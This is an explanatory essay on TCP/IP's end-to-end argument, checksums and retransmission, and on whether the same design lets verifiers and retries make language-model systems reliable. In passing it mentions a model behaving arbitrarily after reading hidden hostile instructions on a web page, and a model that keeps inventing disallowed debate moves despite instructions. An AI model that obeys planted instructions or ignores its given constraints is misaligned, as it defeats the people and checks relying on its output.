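# TCP/IP's end-to-end design as a model for reliable systems built from unreliable AI components

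## How TCP/IP carries data reliably over unreliable networks, and the proposed parallel with AI

TCP/IP is the set of rules by which computers on the Internet exchange data. It is named after its two main parts. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves small blocks of data from one computer to another and may lose or damage them on the way. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the two computers at the ends and turns what IP delivers into a complete, ordered stream. Email, file transfers and much of the web depend on this arrangement. The principle most often cited in its defence is the end-to-end argument, from the 1984 paper *End-to-end Arguments in System Design* by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark. The argument is that the final check belongs where the result is used, because the parts in between cannot do all the checking. The paper's main example is a program that carefully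 copies a file from one computer to another.

Some engineers now cite TCP/IP as a precedent for building reliable systems from unreliable AI. Networks that lose packets still carry bank transfers. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually gives good answers but sometimes makes things up. These engineers argue that it can still be part of a dependable product if something around it catches the failures and tries again. Whether that follows depends on what TCP does and what it needs from the network and the computers at each end.

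### What IP does and leaves undone

A packet is a small block of data that a network carries as a unit, with addresses attached. To send a long file, a computer cuts it into many packets. Routers read each packet's destination address and pass the packet from one network to the next. IP treats every packet as unrelated to every other, according to *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), the specification of the long-dominant version, IPv4. Packets from the same file can therefore take different routes and arrive in the wrong order.

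This service is usually called best-effort delivery, meaning that the network tries to deliver each packet but may lose, repeat, reorder or damage it. According to Postel, IP has no acknowledgements, retransmissions or error control for the data. Its one checksum (a short number computed from data and recomputed later to reveal whether the data changed) covers only the packet's header, which holds the addresses, and not the packet's contents. Each router recomputes the checksum because the header also holds a "time to live" count that falls at every step. A router discards any packet whose header fails the check. It also discards any packet whose count has reached zero, so that stray packets don't circulate forever.

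This was a choice, and the reasons for it are on record. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, set out what the designers had wanted, in order. (DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for the work.) The overriding aim was to join networks that already existed. Below it came seven further goals:

1. Communication should continue despite the loss of networks or gateways.
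2. The Internet should support several types of communication service.
3. It should accommodate a variety of networks.
4. Different organisations should be able to manage their own parts of it.
5. It should be cost-effective.
6. Attaching a new computer should take little effort.
7. Operators should be able to account for the resources used.

The order of the goals matters to Clark, who remarks that a commercial network would have put accountability near the top. Because of the first goal, the designers kept the record of each conversation in the two end computers, where a router failure could not destroy it. Clark calls this arrangement fate-sharing. Because of the second goal, they moved reliability out of IP.

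TCP and IP began as a single protocol meant to give every application reliable delivery. This did not suit two uses, debugging across the network and live speech. People use a debugger when a machine or network is already failing, and requiring every byte to arrive in order may then mean that nothing arrives. In live speech, waiting for a lost packet to be resent disrupts the conversation more than a few milliseconds of silence, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. The designers therefore split the protocol into IP, a basic service that every application could build on, and TCP, an optional layer for applications that could tolerate delays to get complete data.

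To meet the third goal, IP requires little of the underlying networks. Clark assumes that a network can carry a packet of reasonable size and deliver it with reasonable, though imperfect, reliability. TCP can compensate when a network loses some packets, but not when it loses all of them.

### One short message through TCP

Suppose computer A has four bytes to send to computer B. They first open a connection by exchanging three short messages, in which each side picks a starting number and the other confirms it. Let A's starting number be 1000. The opening message uses up that number, so the data begin at 1001. The example below traces an unlucky but ordinary delivery under the current standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (Eddy, 2022).

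1. A gives every byte its own sequence number, here 1001 to 1004.
2. A computes a 16-bit checksum and writes it into the TCP header. The sum covers the data, the header and the source and destination addresses, so it also protects B against packets that went to the wrong machine. A hands the packet to IP, keeps a copy and starts a timer.
3. A router with a full queue drops the packet. Nobody tells A. B has received nothing and so sends nothing.
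4. The timer runs out, and A sends the copy. A bases the waiting time on its measurements of recent round trips, and lengthens it exponentially after each failure so as not to pile more traffic onto a congested network.
5. The second copy arrives with one bit wrong. B recomputes the checksum, finds a mismatch and discards the packet. From A's side this looks exactly like the first loss: silence, then a timeout. A sends a third copy.
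6. The third copy arrives intact. B makes the four bytes available to the application and replies with the number 1005, that of the next byte due. An acknowledgement covers everything before the number it carries, so one reply can confirm many packets.
7. The acknowledgement gets lost. A cannot tell a lost reply from a lost packet, so it sends a fourth copy. B already has everything up to 1004. It discards the duplicate and repeats its 1005, and this time the reply gets through.

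The last step shows why TCP needs sequence numbers as well as timers. Without sequence numbers, B would treat the fourth copy as new data and deliver the same four bytes to the application twice, as the networking textbook on Open Textbooks explains.

If nothing had got through, A would eventually have stopped resending. Eddy sets two thresholds for resending the same data. At the first, which should be at least three retransmissions, TCP triggers the IP layer to check whether the route has failed, and it should also warn the application. At the second, which should correspond to at least 100 seconds, TCP closes the connection. An application can change the second threshold, even to infinity if a user is present to decide when to quit.

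TCP's guarantee is therefore conditional. According to a reference chapter published by O'Reilly, TCP delivers the data intact as long as the network and the two computers are working. When they are not, the application gets an error and can try later, try another server or tell the user. It could do none of these if TCP handed over incomplete data as if it were complete.

### What the checksum detects

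Most of that walk-through depends on step 5, in which B recognises a damaged packet without having seen the original. *Computing the Internet Checksum* (Braden, Borman and Partridge, 1988) describes how to do this. The method is simple enough to do by hand. It pairs up the bytes into 16-bit words, adds the words, adds any carry out of the top of the sum back in at the bottom, and flips every bit of the total.

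Let the four bytes be 12, 34, 56 and 78 in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation in which each digit stands for four bits and the prefix 0x marks a number. Leaving out the header and addresses, A computes:

- the sum, 0x1234 + 0x5678 = 0x68AC
- the complement (every bit flipped), 0x9753

A sends the checksum, 0x9753, with the data. B adds up everything it received, including the checksum. If nothing has changed, the total is 0x68AC + 0x9753 = 0xFFFF, which is sixteen ones in binary, and the packet passes. If one bit is damaged and the first word arrives as 0x1235, the total overflows 16 bits. B adds the carry back to the lowest bit and gets 0x0001, so the packet fails.

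The check misses some errors. Addition gives the same total in any order, so if the two words arrive swapped, as 0x5678 and then 0x1234, the sum is still 0x68AC and the check passes. Two wrong bits can also cancel out. If the same bit flips in both words, from 1 to 0 in the first and from 0 to 1 in the second, the words become 0x1230 and 0x567C, which also add up to 0x68AC.

In a 1978 memo reprinted by Braden and colleagues, William Plummer of the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman put the chance that a message that passes its checksum still contains an error at 2 to the power of minus the number of checksum bits, at most. For 16 bits, that is one in 65,536. This limit fits damage that scrambles data at random, but Plummer already knew of a fault that was not random. A broken network interface had stored zeros in place of the real data, producing all-zero messages that seemed to have valid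 checksums.

Later experience also suggests that TCP's checksum is not enough on its own. In *checksum failure is a kernel bug*, Evan Jones recalls an investigation at Twitter, where on most days no machine saw any packets with a bad TCP checksum. Then a faulty switch corrupted about 10% of the packets passing through it, and roughly 0.5% had two wrong bits, which can cancel out in the checksum. Jones concludes that the usual model is wrong to assume that corruption is spread evenly. Globus, a service that moves large scientific files, does not rely on TCP's checksum either. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) calls 16 bits inadequate and describes a second checksum over each file, computed again after the destination has written the file to storage. If the two values differ, Globus repeats the transfer.

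The checksum is a weak test by modern standards, but a convenient one. It takes only a few additions and works on any data, and nobody has to understand the data to apply it. For the same reason, it can't show whether the data was right to begin with. A pass is good evidence that B received the bytes A sent, but the checksum will also pass if A sent the wrong account number.

### Models, harnesses and the ways they fail

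A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. The learned components discussed here are language models. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and a sampling step picks one, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

Almost everyone uses a language model through a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools it calls (a calculator, a web search, a database) and handles failures. Marc Brooker (2025), on *Marc's Blog*, uses a children's puzzle to show why the distinction between model and system matters. Researchers at Apple had tested whether language models could solve the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time, and a long dispute followed. Brooker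 had a model-based coding tool write a Towers of Hanoi game, and says that such systems have been able to play games like this for several generations of models. In his view, whether the whole system can do the task was always the more important question for an engineer.

Many harnesses include a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a model's output. It may be a program that checks mathematical proofs, software tests, a simple rule, a second model or a person.

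The errors a verifier has to catch depend on how the component fails, and engineers distinguish several kinds of failure. In a crash, the component stops, as when a router loses power or the service running a model goes down in the middle of a task. An erasure is a missing result that can be detected, such as a lost packet, which leaves a gap in the sequence numbers, or a model's refusal to answer. A silent error is a wrong result that looks right, such as two swapped words in a packet whose checksum is still valid, or a model's citation of a nonexistent court case in correct legal form. The broadest category is arbitrary behaviour, which computer scientists call Byzantine after a 1982 thought experiment about generals, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. A Byzantine component may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different recipients or producing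 exactly the output that will pass the check. A router under an attacker's control can behave this way, and so can a model that has read a web page containing hidden hostile instructions.

Erasures take much less redundancy to survive than silent errors. If one bit of data is stored three times, its value can still be recovered when two copies go missing, but when two copies flip, a majority vote gives the wrong value with no sign of a problem. TCP exploits this difference in step 5 above. B discards the damaged packet, which turns a would-be silent error into an erasure, and TCP can fully repair an erasure by sending the data again. A verifier in a harness is likewise meant to turn wrong answers that look right into missing answers.

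*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), which covers language models that query and change databases, criticizes grouping several of these failures under "LLM accuracy" when they need different remedies. It treats reliability as an end-to-end contract between the model-driven program and the database, not just a property of the model.

### The parallel and the people who draw it

Put side by side, the two arrangements look like this.

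| Job | In TCP/IP | In a system built around a model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work, imperfectly | Network | Model |
| Unit of work | Packet | Output |
| Failure that shows itself | Missing packet | Refusal, or no answer in time |
| Test of each unit | Checksum | Verifier |
| Remedy after a failed test | Retransmission | Resampling (asking the model again for a new output) |
| Runs the test and uses the result | Host, the computer at the end | Application: the harness, and the program or person it serves |
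| Last resort | Closed connection and an error | Error, or a hand-over to a person |

The software engineer Vivek Haldar drew the parallel with TCP/IP while defending an earlier comparison between language models and compilers. *LLMs are compilers* had argued that a model translates English into a programming language, much as a compiler translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Critics objected that a compiler is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and a language model is not. Haldar replied in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that all engineering is about combining unreliable parts into reliable systems, and cited the end-to-end paper as the best description of how computing does this. Haldar recommends clear specifications, tests on the output and feedback loops, some of which include a person. Programming is the easiest case because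 one can run the generated code and check whether it does what was intended.

Haldar supports this by listing things inside ordinary computers that already vary from run to run, including memory clean-up, the order in which parallel tasks execute, and caching. The list is weaker support than it seems, because these mostly affect a program's timing and its answer stays right, whereas a language model can vary in whether its answer is right. Memory clean-up, for example, happens at unpredictable moments, but a correct implementation never discards data still in use.

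The critics' complaint has a similar flaw, because a model that always gave the same answer could always be wrong. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* rejects both the comparison with compilers and the habit of blaming randomness whenever a model does something bad. IP is also unpredictable, but TCP copes with it because the receiver can tell a good packet from a bad one.

Jeffrey Snover, who created Microsoft's PowerShell, compares models directly with IP in *LLM Models Are Bullshit Engines* (2026). The title borrows "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. Snover argues that no step in how a model picks its next word checks whether the statement is true, and that wrong answers sound as confident and polished as right ones. But IP is unreliable too. It loses, duplicates and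 reorders packets without reporting it, so engineers put TCP on top. They also built reliable systems from disks that fail and memory chips whose bits flip. Snover's recipe has four steps: recognise that the component is unreliable, characterise how it fails, detect each failure as it happens, and address it by correcting, retrying, falling back to a lesser service or calling a person. Snover considers all four hard for language models, especially characterising how they fail, but still sees them as engineering problems.

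Snover illustrates the recipe with a system in which models debate one another using fifteen permitted types of argumentative move, drawn from argumentation theory. The model invented a sixteenth, and when Snover added it to the list, the model invented more. Telling the model to use only the fifteen did not stop it, nor did telling it to review its move before continuing. A check outside the model solved the problem. Every output must now fit a fixed format, and a small program checks whether the move is one of the fifteen. If it is not, the program compares the invented name with each permitted one, substitutes the nearest if the match is close enough, and otherwise prompts the model again.

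Detecting errors and retrying is TCP's method, and the test resembles a checksum in being quick and mechanical. It doesn't assess the quality of the argument, so a model that labels a move correctly and then argues nonsense passes. The substitution step has no counterpart in TCP, which never tries to reconstruct what a damaged packet was meant to contain. A wrong guess by the harness would put a legitimate label on a move the model did not make, introducing a silent error.

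Others draw a more cautious lesson from the end-to-end argument. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a shared layer through which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) could find and hire one another. The paper argues that such a layer can screen agents, track their reputations and steer work towards the better ones, but cannot ensure that a particular answer is correct, because only the applications at the ends and the people who own them "hold the ground truth".

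Haldar and Snover rely on the ends to recognise a bad result. In TCP, the ends can do this because the sender has the original and can compute a checksum from it. A resent packet has a fresh chance of arriving intact, a duplicate does no harm because its sequence number identifies it, and both ends work towards completing the transfer. The parallel raises the question of which of these conditions still hold when the unreliable component is a model asked for something nobody yet has, and what an engineer can still build where they do not.

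## The end-to-end argument and its premises

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) make their case in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* with a problem they call careful file transfer. A file sits on the disk of computer A. A program must put an undamaged copy on the disk of computer B, knowing that something may fail at several points on the way. The job takes five steps:

1. At A, the transfer program asks the file system to read the file from disk, and receives it in blocks.
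2. The program asks A's communication software to send the data, and that software splits the data into packets.
3. The network carries the packets from A to B.
4. At B, the communication software takes the data out of the packets and hands it to the half of the transfer program that runs there.
5. That half asks B's file system to write the data to disk.

Saltzer and colleagues list five threats to the file, only one of which lies in the network. The disk at A may return wrong data for a file it once stored correctly. Software on either computer may copy the data incorrectly from one area of memory to another. The processor or memory on either computer may suffer a temporary fault during this copying. The network may lose, change or repeat a packet. Either computer may crash partway through the transfer, after doing an unknown amount of the work.

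Saltzer and colleagues see two problems with strengthening every step of the transfer through duplicate copies, timeouts, retries, extra data for detecting errors and a recovery plan for each kind of crash. First, the only defence against software mistakes is correct software, which is hard to write, and the author of the transfer program did not write all the programs it depends on. Second, if each fault is already rare, doing everything three times adds a lot of work for little gain.

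Their alternative is a single check at the end. Each file is stored with a checksum long enough that a damaged file will almost never match it. After the five steps, the part of the program at B reads the new copy back from B's disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If it matches the original's checksum, A declares the transfer complete. Otherwise, the program can start again. When faults are rare, the first try usually works, and Saltzer and colleagues would take two or more failures on the same file as a sign that part of the system needs repair.

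How much this check covers depends on when the program computes each checksum. The original checksum existed before A read the file, so the check covers the reading. B reads its copy back from disk before computing its checksum, so the check also covers the transfer and the writing. In Globus, a scientific file-transfer service, the source computes its checksum while reading the file to send it, according to *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities*. If the source disk returns bad data during that read, both checksums come from the same bad data, so they match. Globus treats the corruption of stored data as outside its scope.

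Suppose the network guarantees perfect delivery. That removes one threat, but the program still needs its checksum for the other four. Once the checksum is in place, the network's guarantee only reduces how often the program has to retry.

### The gateway at M.I.T.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case where programmers omitted the final check. At M.I.T., gateways joined several local networks, and each packet carried a checksum on every hop from one gateway to the next. The designers assumed that the main danger was bits changing during transmission. Application programmers knew about the checksums and assumed the network was reliable.

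Nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault and began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data from its input buffer to its output buffer. It then computed the checksum for the next hop from the damaged copy, so the checksum matched.

Many of an operating system's source files passed through that gateway repeatedly, which made a small error rate harmful. If the swaps fell at random, a 50,000-byte file had about a 5% chance of damage on each pass and about a 40% chance over ten passes. The fault corrupted some files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings and correct them.

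A stronger checksum on each hop would not have helped. The existing checksums correctly verified that the data had crossed each link intact, but the damage occurred inside the machines between links.

### The argument and what it assumes

The end-to-end argument concerns functions, such as reliable delivery or encryption, that a designer could place either in the network or in the applications. Saltzer and colleagues argue that an engineer can implement some of these completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the ends. The network therefore cannot provide them in full on its own, although a partial version may improve performance.

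For reliable delivery, the argument has two premises that they state:

1. Errors can enter at any point between the source of the data and its use, including points outside the network.
2. Only the application knows what a correct result is.

Their example takes three more for granted:

3. The application has a cheap check that rarely passes a wrong result.
4. The application can repeat a failed attempt without harm, and the new attempt has a fresh chance of success.
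5. The ends are trustworthy, so the check runs as intended and its result is honest.

Reliability in the lower layers therefore affects performance but not correctness. The transfer program needs an average of two attempts if half of all attempts fail, and 1.01 if one in a hundred fails. In both cases, the copy it accepts has passed the same checksum.

Some of their other examples rely more heavily on the application's knowledge. The ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, sent the sender a confirmation whenever it delivered a message. Applications never found this very helpful, because a computer can receive a message and then crash before doing what the message asks. Confirmation that the request was carried out is more useful, and only the receiving application can give it. In another example, the bank audits that catch withdrawals from the wrong account also catch coordination errors in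 the underlying database.

Checking a file transfer requires very little knowledge. The copy is correct if it is identical to the original, and a checksum can establish that without any understanding of the contents. A bank's auditors, by comparison, have to know who owned the money. The file transfer check is about the easiest to build. The end-to-end argument applies to both cases, but it is only about where the check belongs, not how hard it is to build.

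*Two Perspectives on the End-to-End Principle*, on the software blog Made of Bugs, draws the discouraging lesson that joining correct parts isn't enough to make a correct system, because correctness always has to be established again for the whole. It also draws a more hopeful lesson, that a designer can choose a few essential properties, such as every transaction appearing exactly once in a ledger, and make a small part of the system responsible for them. As long as that part is correct, errors elsewhere cause delays or visible faults instead of silent disasters, which makes the rest of the system easier to build.

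### Damage that link checks cannot catch

In *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000), Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge investigated whether errors really enter outside the network's own checks. Network hardware computes a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is stronger than TCP's checksum, as a packet leaves one machine and tests it as the packet enters the next. The CRCs on the links in the study should have missed only about one error in four billion. If most damage happened on the wires, packets would almost never have reached TCP's checksum with errors. But in two years of traffic records, between 1 packet in 1,100 and 1 in 32,000 failed the checksum.

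Stone and Partridge collected nearly 500,000 bad packets and identified about 100 patterns of damage. From these they inferred likely causes for roughly half the errors, ranging from memory faults to bugs in TCP software. In a later talk, Partridge (2020) said that most of the errors found in work of that period arose in hosts, routers and middleboxes (machines such as firewalls that inspect or alter passing traffic), which makes the M.I.T. gateway a typical case.

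Stone and Partridge also estimated that between 1 packet in 16 million and 1 in 10 billion contains an error that TCP does not detect. With packets of 1,500 bytes, that is one undetected error per 24 gigabytes at the higher rate and one per 15 terabytes at the lower.

These figures are old, and *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet* (Shannigrahi and Partridge, 2023) says that nobody has done a large study of Internet errors since. Liu and colleagues (2018) provide indirect evidence from four years of scientific file transfers, in which about 1 transfer in 121 delivered a file whose checksum did not match the original's. The Globus developers cite the same team's work for a rate of one failed check per 1.26 terabytes, which falls inside the range that Stone and Partridge's estimate implies. They note that the true rate of corruption may be lower, because the check cannot distinguish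 corruption from a deliberate change to the file during the transfer. The check also covers errors in reading and writing files, which TCP cannot detect.

TCP's checksum may have become less useful since 2000. Partridge mentions unpublished work suggesting that middleboxes now recompute the TCP checksum from scratch when they alter a packet, instead of adjusting the old value as they once did. If a middlebox damages a packet and then recomputes the checksum, the damaged packet has a valid checksum. On such a path, TCP's check no longer runs from end to end, and an application that relies on it is in the same position as the programmers at M.I.T.

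### The faulty switch at Twitter

Packet damage is spread unevenly, so an average can hide severe cases like the faulty switch at Twitter in 2015. *Understanding and Mitigating Packet Corruption in Data Center Networks* describes a similar concentration across 350,000 links in 15 data centres. Corruption affected fewer links than congestion did, but caused heavier losses on them. It also stayed steady over time, regardless of how busy the link was. A dirty connector or bad cable keeps damaging packets until somebody cleans or replaces it.

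A retry that crosses the same bad link is as likely to fail as the attempt before it. This supports the advice to treat repeated failure as a sign of broken equipment. If failures were independent and hit 1 transfer in 121, two in a row would happen about once in 15,000 transfers, so a second failure is good evidence of a cause that will still be present on the third attempt.

At Twitter, TCP should have discarded nearly all the damaged packets, yet corrupt data reached applications. It also reached memcache, a shared store of recently used data, so the errors continued after engineers replaced the switch and stopped only when they cleared the store. Jones, who describes the incident in *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015), first suspected bad luck. Most switches compute a new CRC for every packet they send, because they often modify packets for legitimate reasons. A packet damaged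 inside such a switch therefore leaves with a valid CRC, and among enough of these packets, a few will also match TCP's 16-bit checksum by chance.

The main cause turned out to be on the receiving computers, which had stopped checking. Jones (2016), in *Corrupt data over TCP*, attributes this to a bug in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A bug report from Apache Mesos, a system for running many applications across a cluster of machines, gives the sequence:

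1. The network card tests a damaged packet and finds a bad checksum. It passes the packet on anyway, leaving TCP to repeat the test and discard it.
2. The packet is addressed to a container, an isolated compartment in which an application runs, so the kernel moves it across a virtual network device.
3. The virtual device marks the packet as needing no check.
4. TCP skips the test and delivers the corrupt data to the application.

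Pandurangan and Jones (2015) removed the bug with a patch to *veth*, the virtual device's driver. They believe somebody had added the marking to save work, since data passing between two containers on one machine never crosses a wire and hardly needs a checksum. But those packets carried a different mark, so the shortcut affected only packets from outside, which did need the check.

The gateway at M.I.T. damaged data between two working checks. At Twitter, the check at the destination also failed, because of a bug in the kernel, which application programmers rarely think about. The Twitter case is more evidence that errors can enter anywhere, but it is also a reason not to assume the ends are reliable. Jones recommends that applications attach a stronger check to each message. This would have caught the corruption despite the kernel bug, because the application would have run the check itself.

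### Objections from Moors

Moors (2002), in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, considers the argument valuable but thinks engineers apply it too dogmatically. One objection is to the claim that the ends can ensure integrity "completely". Although two people who share a suitable random key can keep a message completely secret, no check can absolutely guarantee that data has not changed, because some altered version will always pass too.

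This weakens the argument's conclusion, because if a check misses a fixed share of errors, the number of wrong files that get through depends on how many reach it. Shannigrahi and Partridge calculate that if 1 transfer in 121 arrives damaged and a 32-bit check misses one error in about 4.3 billion, the application accepts one wrong file in about 520 billion transfers. If the network made half as many errors, the application would accept wrong files half as often. Reliability in the lower layers therefore does affect correctness, though the effect is tiny because the check is so strong. Shannigrahi and Partridge still do not dismiss it. They estimate that one busy web server handles 44 billion files a year, and at that rate a wrong file would get through about every twelve years.

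Moors also points out that most applications never perform the check that Saltzer and colleagues recommend. They rely instead on TCP, which is not the true end of a file transfer and cannot detect an error made while B writes to disk. One reason is that reading a file back doubles the disk traffic at the destination and takes time. In one test that the Globus developers describe, integrity checking lengthened the transfer of a pebibyte (about 1.1 million gigabytes) from 24 hours to almost 31. Another reason is that errors inside a single computer are usually rare enough to ignore. Moors concludes that the end-to-end argument does not justify the usual reliance on TCP, which depends on trust in the local machine. Adding a check inside that machine is not a simple remedy, because the checking program may itself be wrong.

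Even a good final check gives little help with repairs, because it can show that some component has failed but often not which one. A check on each hop narrows the search. At Twitter, it took a large team to find the cause of such a failure.

Moors thinks the end-to-end argument is wrong about congestion control. When a network has more traffic than it can carry, some senders must slow down. TCP leaves this to the ends, which mostly have to infer congestion from lost packets, although the network is better placed to detect where and when queues are building up. The ends also can't be trusted to slow down, since a sender that ignores congestion gets faster service at everyone else's expense. The case for putting a function at the ends depends on their having the relevant knowledge and an interest in the result, and Moors's objection is that they have neither for congestion control.

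Saltzer and colleagues allowed for such exceptions, calling the argument "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline" and warning that a designer must decide carefully where the ends are.

### Replacing the network with a model

In a system built around a language model, the harness fetches data and writes it into a prompt, servers run the model on the prompt, and the harness interprets the reply and passes it to a tool, another program or a person. Errors can occur at any of these steps, not just when the model runs.

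In the summer of 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs alone. A routing error affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour. A misconfiguration corrupted output during generation. A compiler bug affected another model for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic was still adding affected models to its incident record, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), on 12 September, five days before it closed the incident. These were the same kinds of software and hardware threats as in the file transfer example, and even a flawless model on the same servers would have been exposed to them.

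Missing information is another source of error outside the model. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* describes a person asking how many accounts were reachable from a certain account during March. The true total is 343, but the database returns only its first page of 100 rows, and the model may answer "100". A simple program can reject that answer if the database also reports the total. Otherwise, no model can work out the total from the page it received.

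The same example shows that the knowledge needed to judge correctness is still at the endpoint. "During March" could refer to when two accounts were in contact or to when somebody recorded the contact, and nothing in the database can determine which the person meant. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* therefore recommends checks along the way to limit damage and improve performance, but not as substitutes for a check by someone who knows what the answer is for.

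A reply that arrives on time and in the right format is about as informative as the ARPANET's delivery notice. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent reviewing a contract hires a second agent to summarise the indemnity clauses, which set out who must compensate whom. The summary is clear and well organised, but it mixes up the parties. The first agent receives no error message, timeout or malformed reply, so it copies the mistake into its report.

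The end-to-end argument implies that a better model needs fewer retries but still needs a check at the point of use. Suppose the check catches every wrong answer and each attempt is independent. A model that is right 90% of the time then needs 1.11 attempts on average, and one that is right 99% of the time needs 1.01. Without the check, the better model still gives one wrong answer in a hundred, and that answer may look like a correct one.

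The objection about imperfect checks matters much more for AI components than it did for files. A 32-bit check misses so few errors that the quality of the network hardly affects the final result. But if a verifier misses one wrong answer in ten, improving the model from 90% to 99% accuracy cuts the share of wrong answers among those accepted from about 1.1% to 0.1%. With no verifier, the system's error rate is the same as the model's. The claim that the lower layers affect only performance therefore depends on a strong check, and the weaker the check, the more correctness depends on the model.

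The two premises that Saltzer and colleagues stated also hold for models. The three that their example assumed need proof in each application. The first to prove is that an accurate check exists and takes little work, since a harness usually has no original to compare an answer with.

Repeating an action is also less safe for an agent than for a file transfer. Copying a file twice still leaves one correct file, but an agent that repeats a payment may pay twice. A retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. A model that misread a question once may misread it again, much as a bad cable damages the next packet too.

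The checks at the endpoints also need scrutiny. In the file transfer, a short program made the final check by comparing two numbers, but in a harness a second language model may do it. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* warns that such checkers often fail for the same reasons as the models they check.

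## What an endpoint can check: copies, computations and judgements

A checksum is enough to check a file transfer because the output should equal the input, which already exists when the transfer starts. Storage works the same way, since a disk should return the bytes a program wrote to it.

A computation is supposed to produce something new. If a program multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, a checksum of the 7 and the 8 will not reveal the mistake, and a checksum of the 54 will only show whether that number changed on its way to the user.

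This is already a problem for ordinary processors. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Google engineers including Rama Govindaraju, describes processor cores (the units of a chip that execute instructions) that pass their manufacturing tests but later miscalculate occasionally. Most software assumes that a computer either works correctly or stops. These "mercurial" cores keep running, and often the only symptom is a wrong result. They are extremely rare, but companies with many servers encounter them often enough to treat them as a distinct problem. The defect may affect only some parts of a core, so a small change to a program can greatly change how often errors occur.

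One remedy is to compute the result twice and compare. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a system that repeats a cloud program's operations on data on other cores while the program keeps running. When they injected errors, Orthrus caught 87% of the resulting data corruptions with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four, at an overhead of 2–6%. That overhead is low for a check on computation, but the detection rate is poor by the standards of networks. Even TCP's checksum misses only about one randomly damaged message in 65,536, while Orthrus with four checking cores misses one corruption in 25.

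Comparing two runs also requires that two healthy machines always produce the same result. *Computation-Centric Networking*, by Deng, Montemayor and colleagues, proposes designing cloud services around this requirement. A customer would describe a computation as a deterministic procedure and specify everything it depends on. The provider would sell "the unambiguously correct result" instead of processor time. The paper presents this as an end-to-end argument for cloud computing. The endpoint can check the result by comparing it with another run, because there is only one right value and anyone can rerun the procedure to find it.

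Rerunning a language model is less useful. If the random choices, software and hardware stay the same, a second run can confirm that the model produced a certain text, but not that the text is right. Unlike a correct multiplication program, which defines the answer its user wants, a model interpreting a contract does not define what the contract means. The endpoint therefore has to check the text against some other standard of correctness, and how much work that takes depends on the task.

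### Copies

People use language models for some tasks that only involve copying, and an exact check for these is easy to write. If a model quotes a contract, the harness can search the contract for the quoted words. If a model copies an invoice number from an email to a form, the harness can confirm that the number appears in the email. This check is stricter than a checksum because the harness compares the copy directly with the original.

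Like a checksum, though, it can't reveal an error in the original. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents passed a message along a chain. Partway down, the experimenters replaced an owner's name with a wrong one. The wrong name survived the next three hand-overs in 83–100% of chains, depending on the message's format. In the matching chains without the replacement, the true name survived in 86–100%.

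The agents copied well, and about equally well whether the name was right or wrong. Nothing else in the message indicated the owner, so no agent could have corrected the name from the message alone. An endpoint needs access to the ownership records to catch this error.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some new results are much easier to check than to produce. A person may struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is a more useful example, because the check works for any wrong answer and its error rate is simple to prove. The Latvian mathematician Rusins Freivalds published this check in the 1970s.

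Suppose somebody asks a model to multiply matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The model returns C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50, but the harness does not know this. Instead of redoing the multiplication, it runs Freivalds's test:

1. The harness tosses a coin for each column to get a random list r of zeros and ones. Say r = (1, 1).
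2. It multiplies B by r, which gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15).
3. It multiplies A by that result, which gives (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93).
4. It multiplies C by r, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94).
5. It compares the two results. Since 93 and 94 differ, C is wrong.

A correct C always passes, because multiplying by B and then by A has the same effect as multiplying by their product. A wrong C can still pass if the coin tosses are unlucky. The error here is in the second column, so r = (0, 1) would also have exposed it, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) multiply that column by zero and miss it. Those are two of the four possible lists, so the chance of a miss is one half.

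The chance of missing an error is also at most one half for a matrix of any size. Let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row, including row i. Suppose every coin toss in r is fixed except the one for column j. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the total for row i by d, so the total cannot be zero in both cases, and at least one of the two equally likely outcomes exposes the error.

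Each repeat of the test with new coin tosses halves the risk of passing a wrong answer, so after 20 rounds the risk is less than one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Each round of the test takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take at most 6% as many multiplications as doing the work again.

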